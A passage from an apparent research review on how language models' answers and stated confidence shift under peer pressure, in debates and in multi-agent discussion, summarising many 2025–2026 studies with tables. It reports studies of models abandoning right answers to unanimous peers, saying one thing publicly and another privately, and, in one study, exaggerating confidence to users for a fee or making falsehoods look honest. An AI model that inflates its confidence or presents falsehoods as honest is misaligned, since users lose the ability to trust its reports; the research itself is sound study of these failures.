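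On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the expected calibration error of token-level confidence was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the trivia model and 0.103 for the model trained to agree. The difference of 0.006 between the original and the model trained to agree was not significant ($p = 0.38$), although the paper's title uses the word "collapse". After a correction fitted to 200 separate questions, the error was 0.060 for the original and 0.042 for the model trained to agree, so the training had not made its confidence harder to correct.

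This is weak evidence that such training is harmless. The run lasted only 750 steps, and Sahoo suggests that the model's earlier training made it resist, since it corrected the planted answer in two of three prompts sampled beforehand. The 95% interval for the agreement-trained model's error, 0.082 to 0.135, also allows for a larger effect. The test questions contained no user opinions, and Sahoo measured only token-level confidence. Stated confidence might have changed more, because the bonus directly rewarded confident wording.

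## Peers who all give the same answer

Most of the experiments so far gave the model one other opinion, from an adviser, a user or a stranger. A model that works alongside several others may instead read several answers before giving its own, and sometimes those answers all agree. The usual way to study this comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. In his 1951 experiments, a volunteer sat with seven to nine actors and judged which of three lines matched a fourth. On some trials, the actors all answered first and chose an obviously wrong line. The volunteers gave the same wrong answer on about 32% of these trials, but on only about 5.5% when one actor gave the right answer.

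Following a unanimous group can be reasonable. Suppose the model that is 70% sure the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 25.3 learns that six other models, each right 80% of the time, all picked 16.8. If the six judged independently, the model should become more than 99.9% sure of 16.8. If they are copies of one another, they count as one opinion, and the model should be only 63% sure of 16.8. So a model that switches to a unanimous answer could reasonably be more or less confident than before, depending on how much its peers tend to make the same errors.

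### Seven wrong peers

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) recreated Asch's conformity experiment with 12 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were a text version of the line judgment, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone, and only the questions it got right counted. Those questions were then asked again in a new conversation that left out the model's earlier answer and showed seven participants all choosing the same wrong option.

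The models adopted the wrong option in 13.3% of cases, or 6.7% when the prompt asked them to reason first. They conformed most on the tasks that the other models found hardest, which is sensible if they were less sure of those answers. Having one peer give the right answer didn't lower the conformity rate on average (14.1%). The four largest models conformed slightly less in that case, but five of the smaller ones conformed more.

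The researchers then told each model which group it belonged to and labeled the peers as members of that group or another one.

| Label on the seven peers | Wrong answer adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Same model family | 16.4% |
| GPT models | 6.9% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Same color group | 16.4% |
| Other color group | 4.2% |

The rise for the same model family was not statistically significant ($p = 0.09$), mainly because of Llama 3.2 3B, which conformed in 40.8% of cases without labels and less often with any label. The fall for GPT models was significant.

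This pattern is the opposite of what the evidence warrants, because models from one family probably share more errors than unrelated models do, so their agreement should count for less. It is doubtful that the models were estimating shared errors at all, since an arbitrary division into Blue and Green groups produced an even larger difference. The family label also doesn't show how a model treats exact copies of itself. The other family was always GPT, so part of the fall could be specific to that name.

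### Answers change more than stated confidence

Soffer and colleagues recorded only answers. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, also asked for confidence, as a whole number from 1 to 10. The prompt defined 1 as guessing, 5 as probably right but easily wrong, and 10 as virtually certain. They treat these ratings as a rough signal and not as probabilities, so their results can't be used to calculate a calibration error.

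Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then read the answers of six scripted peers and answered again, with their own first answer still visible. The peers all gave the right answer in one condition and all gave the same wrong answer in another. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

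When all the peers were wrong, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, compared with 15.6% in the mixed condition. When all the peers were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7%. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

Part of that gap comes from the mixed condition, in which the right answer has three votes and no wrong answer has more than one. Switching to six correct peers only extends that lead, while six wrong peers reverse it. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions differ too, since those a model first gets wrong are likely to be harder. Without the comparison to the mixed condition, the gap shrinks to 11 points, and it disappears for Qwen 2.5 7B, which followed a unanimous group almost every time.

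The table shows these rates for each model, along with the average change in stated confidence among the answers that changed.

| Model | Right answers abandoned, all peers wrong | Change in confidence | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.5% | −0.94 | 98.2% | −0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | −0.97 | 39.9% | −1.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | −0.19 | 5.0% | −0.07 |
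| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | +0.03 | 59.0% | −0.14 |
| All four | 62.9% | −0.46 | 51.5% | −0.45 |

These ratings measure confidence in the model's current answer, so they may barely change even when the model has reversed its opinion. A small drop could be correct if the model counted the whole group as one opinion.

Stated confidence fell by the same amount whether the group had corrected the model or misled it, which is a more serious problem for anyone relying on it. The averages could hide larger rises and falls on individual questions, but Mistral's average confidence fell further after corrections than after new errors, which is the opposite of what it should do.

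Confidence dropped much more when the peers expressed doubt. In another set of prompts, some of the six peers named an answer, split between right and wrong, and the rest said things like "I am not sure about this one."

| Peers naming an answer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 25.3% | 31.2% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| Change in confidence | −2.93 | −0.90 | −0.54 | −0.33 |

Confidence fell by almost three points when none of the six peers named an answer, about nine times as much as when all six took a position, even though the peers gave no evidence for any option. They were scripted to express doubt however hard the question was, so their doubt was not a sign of difficulty that would justify some decline. The models may have picked up the hesitant tone of the text. Or, if Kumaran is right that stated confidence partly reflects readiness to commit to an answer, reading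 six hesitant peers may have made the models less ready to commit.

Titles such as "team leader" had a smaller effect than agreement. Giving one peer a title in the mixed condition raised the share of right answers abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%. In another test, one to five peers had titles and backed one answer, while the others backed the opposite answer. Going from one titled peer to five made the models switch to the titled peers' answer about 30 points more often when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the titles, but the number of peers backing the answer rose at the same time, so the size of the majority could explain most of it.

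The confidence ratings from this test suggest the same. When the model's first answer was right and five of the six peers disagreed with it, average confidence fell by 0.54 points if those five had titles and by 0.59 points if only the peer who agreed had one. When five peers with titles agreed with the model, its confidence didn't rise (−0.04), although it may already have been near the top of the scale.

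Asking the models to reason step by step, or to reflect before a final answer, reduced both the harm from peers who were unanimously wrong and the benefit from peers who were unanimously right. When the peers were right, models using step-by-step reasoning corrected 32.5% of their wrong answers instead of 52.7%. These figures include the prompts with titles.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

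Qu and colleagues didn't include a condition without peers. Even when all six peers said they were unsure, Mistral and Llama changed about 44% of their answers, so many of the changes in the other conditions may have had little to do with the peers' views.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, provide the missing control. Five instances of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions separately. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each instance reconsidered its answer in separate calls. In one call it saw only its own previous answer, and in another it also saw the answers of the other four. (A third call added their reasoning, which matters more for debate.)

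The instances changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone and 46.9% when they could see their peers' answers. Of the answers that changed with peers in view, 55% also changed without them, so without this control those changes would have looked like social influence. Of the answers that stayed the same in the control, 29.3% were replaced by a peer's answer when peers were in view. This figure probably still includes some chance changes, because an answer that stayed the same in one call without peers might have changed in a second.

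The control rate depends heavily on the questions, the wording and the model. The 37% comes from questions that GPT-4o had already answered inconsistently. On a set of hard science questions that included those with unanimous answers, a request to "reconsider" changed 16.7% of answers and a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8%. On contested MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when answering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Seeing peers' answers reduced Qwen3-Plus's rate to 47.8%.

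The direction of the changes also complicates the claim that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Of the 960 answers that stayed the same in the control but changed after exposure to a peer, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Instances that started out wrong often had no correct peer. When Hao and colleagues excluded those cases and adjusted for how many peers shared the first answer, instances adopted a peer's right answer 33% of the time and a peer's wrong answer 24% of the time.

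That order reversed when none of the four peers shared the instance's answer, the situation closest to Asch's. Instances then gave up 68% of 98 right answers and corrected 60% of 178 wrong ones, although both samples were small. Models may therefore be easier to mislead than to correct only when no peer agrees with them.

The peers were copies of the model, though the prompt didn't say so. Their answers gave the group little new information, as Barnett's argument about dependent opinions would suggest. A majority vote was right on 77.2% of all 4,900 questions after the instances saw one another's answers, and on 77.4% after they reconsidered alone.

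### Whether initial confidence predicts yielding

If models followed Bayes' rule, their confidence before exposure would help predict which answers they change. But GPT-4o's confidence varied little. Across all first answers, its stated confidence averaged 99.5% when it was right and 97.2% when it was wrong, and its token-level confidence averaged 91.7% and 87.1%. The differences were just as small between the contested answers it changed and those it kept.

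| Contested answers | Average stated confidence | Average token-level confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Changed without peers | 96.4% | 84.5% |
| Gave way to a peer's answer | 96.7% | 85.8% |
| Never changed | 97.4% | 88.6% |

The last two rows differ by 0.7 points in stated confidence, much less than the standard deviation of 5 to 7 points within each group. Their token-level confidence differs by 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of about 20. GPT-4o was also very poorly calibrated before any exposure. On the contested questions, it was right 37% of the time, but its average stated confidence was above 96% in every row.

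Hao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict when a model would switch from a right answer to a peer's wrong one. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.79 using only the peers' votes, but did no better than chance (0.48) using only other features, such as confidence and the length of the reasoning.

Initial confidence was much more informative on a broader set of questions. In a separate test, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus faced three peers backing a wrong answer and one backing the right answer, on 14,055 items that both models had first answered correctly. GPT-4o's initial confidence was 1.33 standard deviations lower for the answers it abandoned than for those it kept, and for Qwen3-Plus the difference was 1.83. Initial confidence can thus help identify which answers a model is likely to keep, but once a question is contested, the peers' votes predict far better whether the model will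 switch.

High confidence doesn't always protect an answer. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, measured how far the probability of the right answer exceeded that of a particular wrong one, then had three agents insist on the wrong one. Under the more aggressive wording, Qwen 2.5 7B's fitted compliance rate was still above 60% when this margin was close to its maximum of 1. InternLM3 8B almost never complied once the margin exceeded 0.6, and Llama 3.1 8B became gradually more resistant as the margin grew.

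Zhang and Chen interpret the Qwen result as a gap between what a model knows and what it says. But they used raw token probabilities, which can be far too extreme, as Gemma's were in the latitude experiment (99.9% before rescaling, 88% after). On a two-option question, if three independent peers who are each right 80% of the time all disagree with the model, they should not overturn a well-calibrated 99.9%, but they should reduce 88% to about 10%. Some of Qwen's compliance could therefore be a reasonable response from a model whose probabilities overstate what it knows. That explanation is less likely to account for the effect of aggressive wording, which adds pressure but no evidence.

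### Whether models that yield have changed their minds

A person who gives in to a group may be persuaded or may only be going along. The same distinction would affect what a model's stated confidence means, since the model could report high confidence in the group's answer in either case. One way to investigate is to look for traces of the model's original view inside the network.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested a model on facts that require two steps, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The answer is Madrid, and nobody in the conversation mentions the intermediate step, Spain. After the model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. As the model began its second answer, the researchers checked whether "Spain" was still represented in its activations. They used the Jacobian lens, a technique that translates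 activations into words the model is disposed to produce.

The trace score in the table is the share of readings in which the original intermediate step was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated name. It covers only cases where the model switched to the peers' answer. The last two columns come from a version that hid the model's earlier answer.

| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Trace | Gave in, answer hidden | Trace |
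|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Three of the four models still showed a clear trace of the original step when their earlier answer was visible, and all four did when it was hidden. Hiding the answer also made three of the models give in to their peers more often, Qwen3.5-4B far more often, while Llama gave in less. Hiding first answers had a similar effect in the latitude experiment, where it made models switch more often.

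The trace is real but often faint. When Ni and Zou counted only the ten highest-ranked tokens, the score with the answer visible fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other three models. Models that gave in represented both the original step and the step behind the peers' answer.

Strengthening the activation pattern for the original step tested whether the trace could still affect the answer. At the best setting, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated name. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Gemma and Llama showed no effect.

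A trace is not a belief, and Ni and Zou don't claim that it is. A model can work out "Spain" from the question alone, as the hidden-answer results show, and still believe the group's final answer. Nor does a missing trace show that a model was persuaded. When a coordinator ordered the models to state a given answer, the trace nearly vanished in three of the four, although nobody had tried to convince them. An earlier attempt to read the original answer itself, as an option letter, failed a similar check in all 1,000 cases.

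A simpler approach is to ask the model twice, once in public and once in private. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues did this in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (2026), using teams built from nine models. In their main task, each agent held some of the clues needed to choose between two job candidates. In every round, it gave a public recommendation and also a private one, in a separate call where it was told that no one would see the reply.

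Three rates summarize the dynamics. The withholding rate $c$ is how often an agent whose private answer differs from the majority's publicly states the majority's answer. The internalization rate $a$ is how often an agent that does this also changes its private answer to the majority's. The net correction rate $\gamma$ is how much more often visible disagreement changes private answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

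Suppose nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. In each round, the group loses a share $ca$ of its right answers to the majority, while openly stated dissent adds a share $(1-c)\gamma$. The number of right answers therefore changes by a factor of

$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma$$

and the correct minority grows only if $\Lambda$ is above 1, which requires

$$c < c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

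With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, for instance, the threshold is about 55%. The minority grows by 16% per round if agents withhold 40% of the time and shrinks by 17% per round if they withhold 70%. As the model predicts, teams in the main task gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate was above the threshold.

"Withholding" is a slightly misleading name because it also covers agents that the majority has persuaded. Only a share $c(1-a)$ of agents, or 20% in the example with 40% withholding, say one thing publicly and another privately. When Mansuri and colleagues had agents always state their private view, discussion became more useful for GPT-4o mini but not for the other three models they tested this way, whose public and private answers already mostly agreed. In models that reason before answering, the private answer tended to move with the majority, and turning reasoning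 off made this less common.

By this measure, most of the newer models weren't just going along with the group. But a private answer is only a reply to a different prompt, and Mansuri and colleagues don't treat it as proof of what a model believes. Neither they nor Ni and Zou asked models for their confidence, so we don't know whether a model would report lower confidence in a majority answer that it gives only in public.

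## Two models arguing opposite sides

Unlike the models in the last experiments, which could adopt their peers' answer, a debater has to argue against the other side even if it finds that side's case convincing. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models hold 60 debates on policy motions, with one model arguing for the motion and another against over three rounds. After every speech, each model privately bet a number from 0 to 100 on its own victory, which Prasad and Nguyen treat as its stated chance of winning.

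The models' stated chance of winning averaged 72.9% at the start and 83.3% by the final round. In 37 of the 60 debates (61.7%), both sides finished by claiming at least a 75% chance, and in all 60, both finished above 50%.

### Overconfidence without an answer key

Policy motions have no correct answer, so nobody can mark a debater's position right or wrong. But each debate has exactly one winner. Over 60 debates there are 120 debaters and 60 wins, so the average debater wins 50% of the time, whoever the winners are. Expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate, which gives a minimum for the final round:

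$$\mathrm{ECE} \ge |83.3\% - 50\%| = 33.3 \text{ points}$$

The same calculation gives at least 22.9 points at the start.

This minimum doesn't depend on the judge. Prasad and Nguyen had a jury of AI models pick the winners, and it chose the side opposing the motion in 71.7% of debates, perhaps because the motions were hard to defend or the jury was biased. Even if opponents of a motion really had a 72% chance of winning, calibrated debaters would have claimed 72% on one side and 28% on the other, and the average would still be 50%.

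The design also deals with a problem in ordinary tests, where a model can look more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. In a debate, whatever makes a motion harder for one side makes it easier for the other.

The main condition can't identify which models are overconfident. A strong model may rightly expect to beat a weak one 80% of the time, in which case the weak one should claim 20%. If both claim 80%, their combined estimates are 60 points too high, but the weak model could account for the whole excess. A model's chances also depend on which side it argues. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, so a calibrated debater should lower its estimate when it has to defend a position it rejects.

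Prasad and Nguyen take high confidence on both sides as a sign of systematic overconfidence. This is slightly too strong for a single contest. Two poker players with good cards can each reasonably claim an 80% chance of winning because neither sees the other's hand, even though someone who saw all the cards would know that both figures can't be right. Over many hands, however, the players' estimates must average 50% to be accurate. Private information can't explain the 83.3% figure, because it is already an average over all the debates, and debaters, who argue in the open, have much less hidden information than poker players.

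### Debates between copies

Prasad and Nguyen had models debate copies of themselves to remove differences in strength. Any average stated confidence above 50% in this condition therefore reflects the model's own overconfidence.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, ended debates against its own copy with an average stated chance of winning of 88.4%. If both copies state 88.4% in the same debate, their chances add up to 176.8%, although only one can win. The winner's squared error is $(1-0.884)^2 \approx 0.01$ and the loser's is $0.884^2 \approx 0.78$, so their average Brier score is about 0.40. If both had stated 50%, which requires no knowledge of the motion, they would have had a better score of 0.25.

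Prasad and Nguyen ran two further versions of these debates. In one, they told the models that each had exactly a 50% chance of winning. In the other, each model could see its opponent's bets.

| Condition | Average at the start | Average at the end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, private bets | 72.9% | 83.3% | 10.4 points |
| Identical models, private bets | 64.1% | 75.2% | 11.1 points |
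| Identical models, told the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 7.1 points |
| Identical models, visible bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 10.7 points |

Telling the models the right answer, 50%, removed their initial overconfidence. The starting average of exactly 50.0% suggests that most models simply repeated the number in the prompt, and that they understood the bet as a probability of winning, not a mark for the quality of their speeches. The average still rose by seven points over the debate. One copy might reasonably have risen from 50% to 57% after a good exchange, but then the other should have fallen to 43%.

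The condition with visible bets could show whether models bluff, since a debater might exaggerate its confidence to intimidate an opponent that can see the number. But the result is compatible with no effect or a large one, because the paper describes the condition inconsistently. The main text says the 50% statement was left out, while the prompt in the appendix includes it. If the models did not see the statement, the averages are almost the same as with private bets, which suggests no bluffing overall. If they did see it, the right comparison is with the third row of the table, and visibility raised the final average by 17 points.

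### Why confidence rose during the debates

The starting level could reflect a habit of stating about 70% confidence in anything. The rise is more relevant here because it came after the models had read an opponent's case against them. A strong argument from one side should raise that side's chance and lower the other's by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged, but the average rose in all four conditions.

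The models may have become more confident because of their own speeches rather than their opponents'. None of the four conditions separated these effects by having a model make its case three times without an opponent. The latitude experiment gives some reason to suspect the model's own text, since just seeing its earlier answer made Gemma 3 12B 21 points overconfident in that answer, and a debater sees more than that: several paragraphs it wrote to make its side look as good as possible. The opponent's case might even have lowered confidence, but by less than the model's own speeches raised it.

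Models that read a debate without taking part offer a partial comparison with models that argue. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), models judged arguments for a correct and an incorrect statement, after researchers had induced a false belief in some of them. In one version, the misled Qwen judges' average confidence rose from 93.2 to 98.3 after they read both sides, while their accuracy fell from 30.7% to 4.1%. These judges wrote no arguments and had no side to defend, so a model's confidence can rise despite opposing arguments even when it hasn't argued itself. However, they started with a view and read arguments for it as well as against it.

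### A bet need not be a belief

The debaters' bets may also overstate the confidence they would have reported if asked for a plain estimate. At even odds, a player who stakes $s$ with a chance $p$ of winning expects to gain $s(2p-1)$. When $p$ is above 50%, this gain grows with the stake, so a player who is 55% sure should stake everything. Debaters who reasoned purely in this way would have bet 100 or 0. The averages suggest that most didn't, but a weaker tendency to inflate bets for this reason would be hard to detect.

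Models can report a confidence level that differs from the probability of success they have been given. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told a model its true probability of being right on a task and let it choose what confidence to signal to a user, who then decided whether to delegate the task. The model earned a fee for delegated work but risked its reputation if it failed. In 75 of 100 combinations of conditions, it signaled high confidence at least half of the time when its probability of being right was low. Because the model had been told that probability, this was exaggeration rather than misjudgment.

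Prasad and Nguyen's debaters had no user to persuade and, in the private conditions, no audience for their stated confidence. Still, Prasad and Nguyen found that the models' private reasoning sometimes didn't match the confidence levels they gave. Some of the excess confidence may come from how the models approached the bet.

### Rating a performance instead of a claim

Unlike most of the models in earlier experiments, the debaters rated their chance of winning, which is a forecast of the judge's decision. For example, a model assigned to argue that the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 25.3 could, without contradiction, be 90% sure that it will win and only 30% sure that the latitude is 25.3. A model that confused the two questions would report its confidence in its case as though it were confidence in the facts.

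Kumaran inferred from models' later decisions that stated confidence partly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) measured commitment and confidence in correctness separately. After each answer, the model rated how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not it was true, and how likely the answer was to be factually correct. Both scales had ten named categories, which the researchers converted to scores from 0.05 to 0.95. The main tests used Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash on ethically charged choices, scenarios that pressured the model to mislead, and statements with a known truth value.

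The instructions varied what kind of answer the model had to give and how it had to present it. In the version closest to an honest advocate's job, the model had to give the answer it believed correct, as confidently and persuasively as possible. Compared with a neutral instruction, this raised Qwen's defensibility rating by 10 to 13 points and its truth rating by 5 to 9 points, depending on the questions. For the other two models, neither rating moved by as much as five points on any set of questions. The persuasive role may not explain all of Qwen's increase in the truth rating. The neutral instruction didn't explicitly ask for the correct answer, so some of the answers themselves may have improved when the model was asked for one.

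The model's ratings of defensibility and truth separated much more clearly when it had to give a false answer. Asad and colleagues compared having the model state the falsehood plainly with having it make the falsehood appear honest. Among answers that a monitoring model classed as deceptive in both cases, GPT-OSS rated the honest-seeming ones 20 to 26 points more defensible but no more likely to be true.

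Asking for maximum certainty made the gap even larger. On the ethical choices, Qwen's average defensibility rating for deceptive answers rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its truth rating stayed near the bottom of the scale (0.07 and 0.05). But this instruction also told the model to report the highest confidence category it could justify, and the response form labeled the defensibility rating "Confidence" and the truth rating "Truth Confidence". Qwen may have raised its defensibility rating because that label matched the wording of the instruction.

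If a debater's estimate of its chance of winning behaves like the defensibility rating, it could rise during a debate even if the model's view of the motion stayed the same. The result would then be less worrying for a user who asks whether a claim is true, but more worrying for one who asks a model that has been arguing a case how confident it is, without saying in what. In a small test by Asad and colleagues, human readers shown two deceptive answers preferred the one the model had rated more defensible in 37 of 47 comparisons.

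*The Confident Liar* (2026) suggests that an agent's role can also affect its token-level confidence. It compares an agent that builds an argument with one that audits it, and interprets the difference in their token probabilities as a sign that support is more predictable than criticism. These probabilities cover all the words in a response, so they mostly reflect how predictable the wording is.

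### Asking again in a fresh context

When a model is told to lie, its truth rating for the answer may only reflect that instruction. To test this, Asad and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked the same model to rate it again in a new conversation. The model saw only the original question and the final answer, without the earlier instruction, reasoning or ratings. The table shows average truth ratings for deceptive answers to the plain request for a falsehood. The lowest possible rating is 0.05.

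| Model | Ethical choices, with instruction | Ethical choices, fresh context | Pressure scenarios, with instruction | Pressure scenarios, fresh context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.062 | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.206 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.133 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.086 | 0.207 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

In four of the six cases, the rating rose by 8 to 14 points without the instruction. The instruction had therefore lowered the ratings, but they remained low without it. Asad and colleagues conclude that the instruction doesn't fully explain the low ratings.

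These answers only weakly test the role's influence. The model was told to say something false, usually did, and then rated its answer as probably false, so the instruction and an honest assessment both favored a low rating. Answers that the monitor did not class as deceptive despite the instruction, such as refusals or answers the model openly labeled as incorrect, are more informative. Qwen's average truth ratings for these ranged from 0.06 to 0.57 under the instruction and from 0.47 to 0.94 in a fresh context. The groups were small, with 11 to 52 answers each, and it isn't clear what it means for a refusal to be factually correct. But the differences are large enough to show that an assigned role can strongly distort a stated probability of truth, even when the question tells the model to consider only the truth.

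A fresh context doesn't settle which number is right, either. Asad and colleagues also measured P(True), a token-level measure, for the same fixed answers. It broadly agreed with the second stated rating for Qwen but not for GLM. For the deceptive answers in the first column pair of the table, GLM's stated rating was 0.207 but its P(True) was 0.565. They consider P(True) unreliable for GLM, partly because on the pressure scenarios, when nobody had asked for a falsehood, it was nearly as high for deceptive answers (0.890) as for others (0.933).

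A researcher could apply the same procedure to debates by giving a model the finished transcript in a new conversation, without revealing which speeches it wrote, and asking for each side's chance of winning. If two copies of QwQ-32B each gave their own side an 88% chance while debating but about 50% when reading the transcript, the excess would come from their role or their memory of having argued. If the estimates stayed high for whichever side the model had written, the more likely cause would be a preference for its own style of argument. Prasad and Nguyen's four conditions don't include this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 33-point excess comes from being an advocate.

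### Whether the result extends to factual questions

*CRAwDAD* (2025) provides some evidence from questions that do have right answers. Two models debated causal reasoning problems and could change their answers, since the aim was to agree on one. A model's confidence did not fall when it defended its answer against the other's criticism, which resembles what Prasad and Nguyen found. Its confidence usually rose considerably when the other model persuaded it. Some increase is reasonable, because two models that agree can both be right, and each has gained a supporting opinion. The debates also corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence, so high initial confidence didn't prevent the models from changing their minds when they had no side to defend.

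Prasad and Nguyen tested ten models from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with models released in 2026. GPT-5's resistance to false claims from users doesn't indicate whether newer models would state less than 83% confidence in these debates, because a debater can refuse to concede and still be badly overconfident about winning.

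## Debate that ends in agreement

In most multi-agent debates, the agents are free to change their answers, and the aim is to find the right one. These cooperative debates tend to end with the agents giving the same answer and stating high confidence in it. Agreement should raise their confidence only to the extent that their opinions are independent.

### How a cooperative debate runs

In the first round, each agent answers the question alone, usually with reasons and sometimes with a confidence score. In the second round, each agent sees the question again with its own answer and the other agents' answers and reasons, then keeps or changes its answer. Later rounds repeat this with the latest messages. The debate stops when the agents agree or after a fixed number of rounds. A majority vote or a moderator then decides the group's answer.

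As in the experiments with unanimous peers, some of the changes between the first and last rounds might have happened without any peers. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to omit a no-peer control. A single copy of Qwen 2.5 7B solved 25.6% of the paper's hard arithmetic problems, while ten copies that debated for three rounds and then voted solved 58.8%. But ten copies that revised their answers alone for three rounds and then voted solved 61.0%, so the improvement didn't depend on the exchange between agents.

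Measurements of confidence need the same control. Just seeing its own earlier answer can make a model overconfident in it, and a debating agent sees that answer in every round after the first.

### Ten copies of one model

Bertalanič and Fortuna formed teams of ten identical agents from each of three small open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Ministral 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B). The teams answered questions from two sets. GSM-Hard consists of school-level word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard has multiple-choice questions on subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 of the GSM-Hard problems, and every other combination of model and question set used 100 questions. The researchers ran each experiment three times.

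In the debate condition, each agent saw its nine peers' answers, shortened reasoning, and stated confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt warned that the peers might be wrong. Agents in the no-peer condition received the same request to reconsider, with their own previous answer but no peer messages. In a third condition, called noise, agents received reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone has an effect.

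The table shows the results after the third round, in percentage points. Overconfidence is the agents' average stated confidence minus the percentage of agents that were right. The right–wrong gap is the average confidence of agents that were right minus that of agents that were wrong.

| Model and questions | Overconfidence: debate | Alone | Noise | Right–wrong gap: debate | Alone | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
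| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 41.8 | 43.7 | 43.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 83.7 | 60.6 | 73.5 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 52.4 | 56.0 | 64.1 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 35.2 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 39.9 | 34.7 | 37.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 40.9 | 43.4 | 45.7 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Agents were extremely overconfident in every condition. Compared with working alone, debate increased overconfidence in three cases and reduced it in the other three. These differences came almost entirely from changes in accuracy, because average stated confidence never differed by more than 1.6 points. In the most striking case, Ministral on GSM-Hard, 14.4% of agents were right after debate and 37.3% after working alone, but their average stated confidence was 98.1% and 97.9%, respectively.

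The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was smaller after debate than after working alone in all six cases, and Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that debate makes confidence less able to separate the two. But unrelated reasoning, the noise condition, also narrowed the gap in all six cases, and in four of them by at least as much as debate did. Real peers left a smaller gap than noise only for Ministral. Much of the loss could therefore come from the extra text in the prompt, whatever it contains.

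It's also unclear how large the models' gaps were before debate. In the first round, between 78.5% and 95.6% of scores were exactly 100, depending on the model. The gap was 1.6 points for Qwen, 4.6 for Ministral and 1.7 for Llama, although Bertalanič and Fortuna don't say which question set these figures describe. Qwen's gap after debate was 2.4 points on one set and 1.4 on the other, close to where it started. So working alone may have widened Qwen's gap, while debate mostly kept it from widening.

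Agreement among agents could also serve as a measure of the group's confidence, in place of their stated scores. If nine of ten agents give the same answer, the group's confidence in it would be about 90%. Bertalanič and Fortuna report both the average share of agents behind the most common answer and the accuracy of the vote, so we can compare the two.

| Model and questions | Debate: agreement | Accuracy of vote | Excess | Alone: agreement | Accuracy of vote | Excess |
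|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 83.5% | 58.8% | 24.7 | 73.0% | 61.0% | 12.0 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 42.3% | 20.7% | 21.6 | 55.2% | 48.3% | 6.9 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 67.6% | 39.3% | 28.3 | 46.5% | 41.0% | 5.5 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 90.1% | 60.7% | 29.4 | 81.7% | 66.7% | 15.0 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 83.5% | 62.0% | 21.5 | 84.1% | 65.3% | 18.8 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 79.6% | 45.0% | 34.6 | 64.0% | 47.7% | 16.3 |

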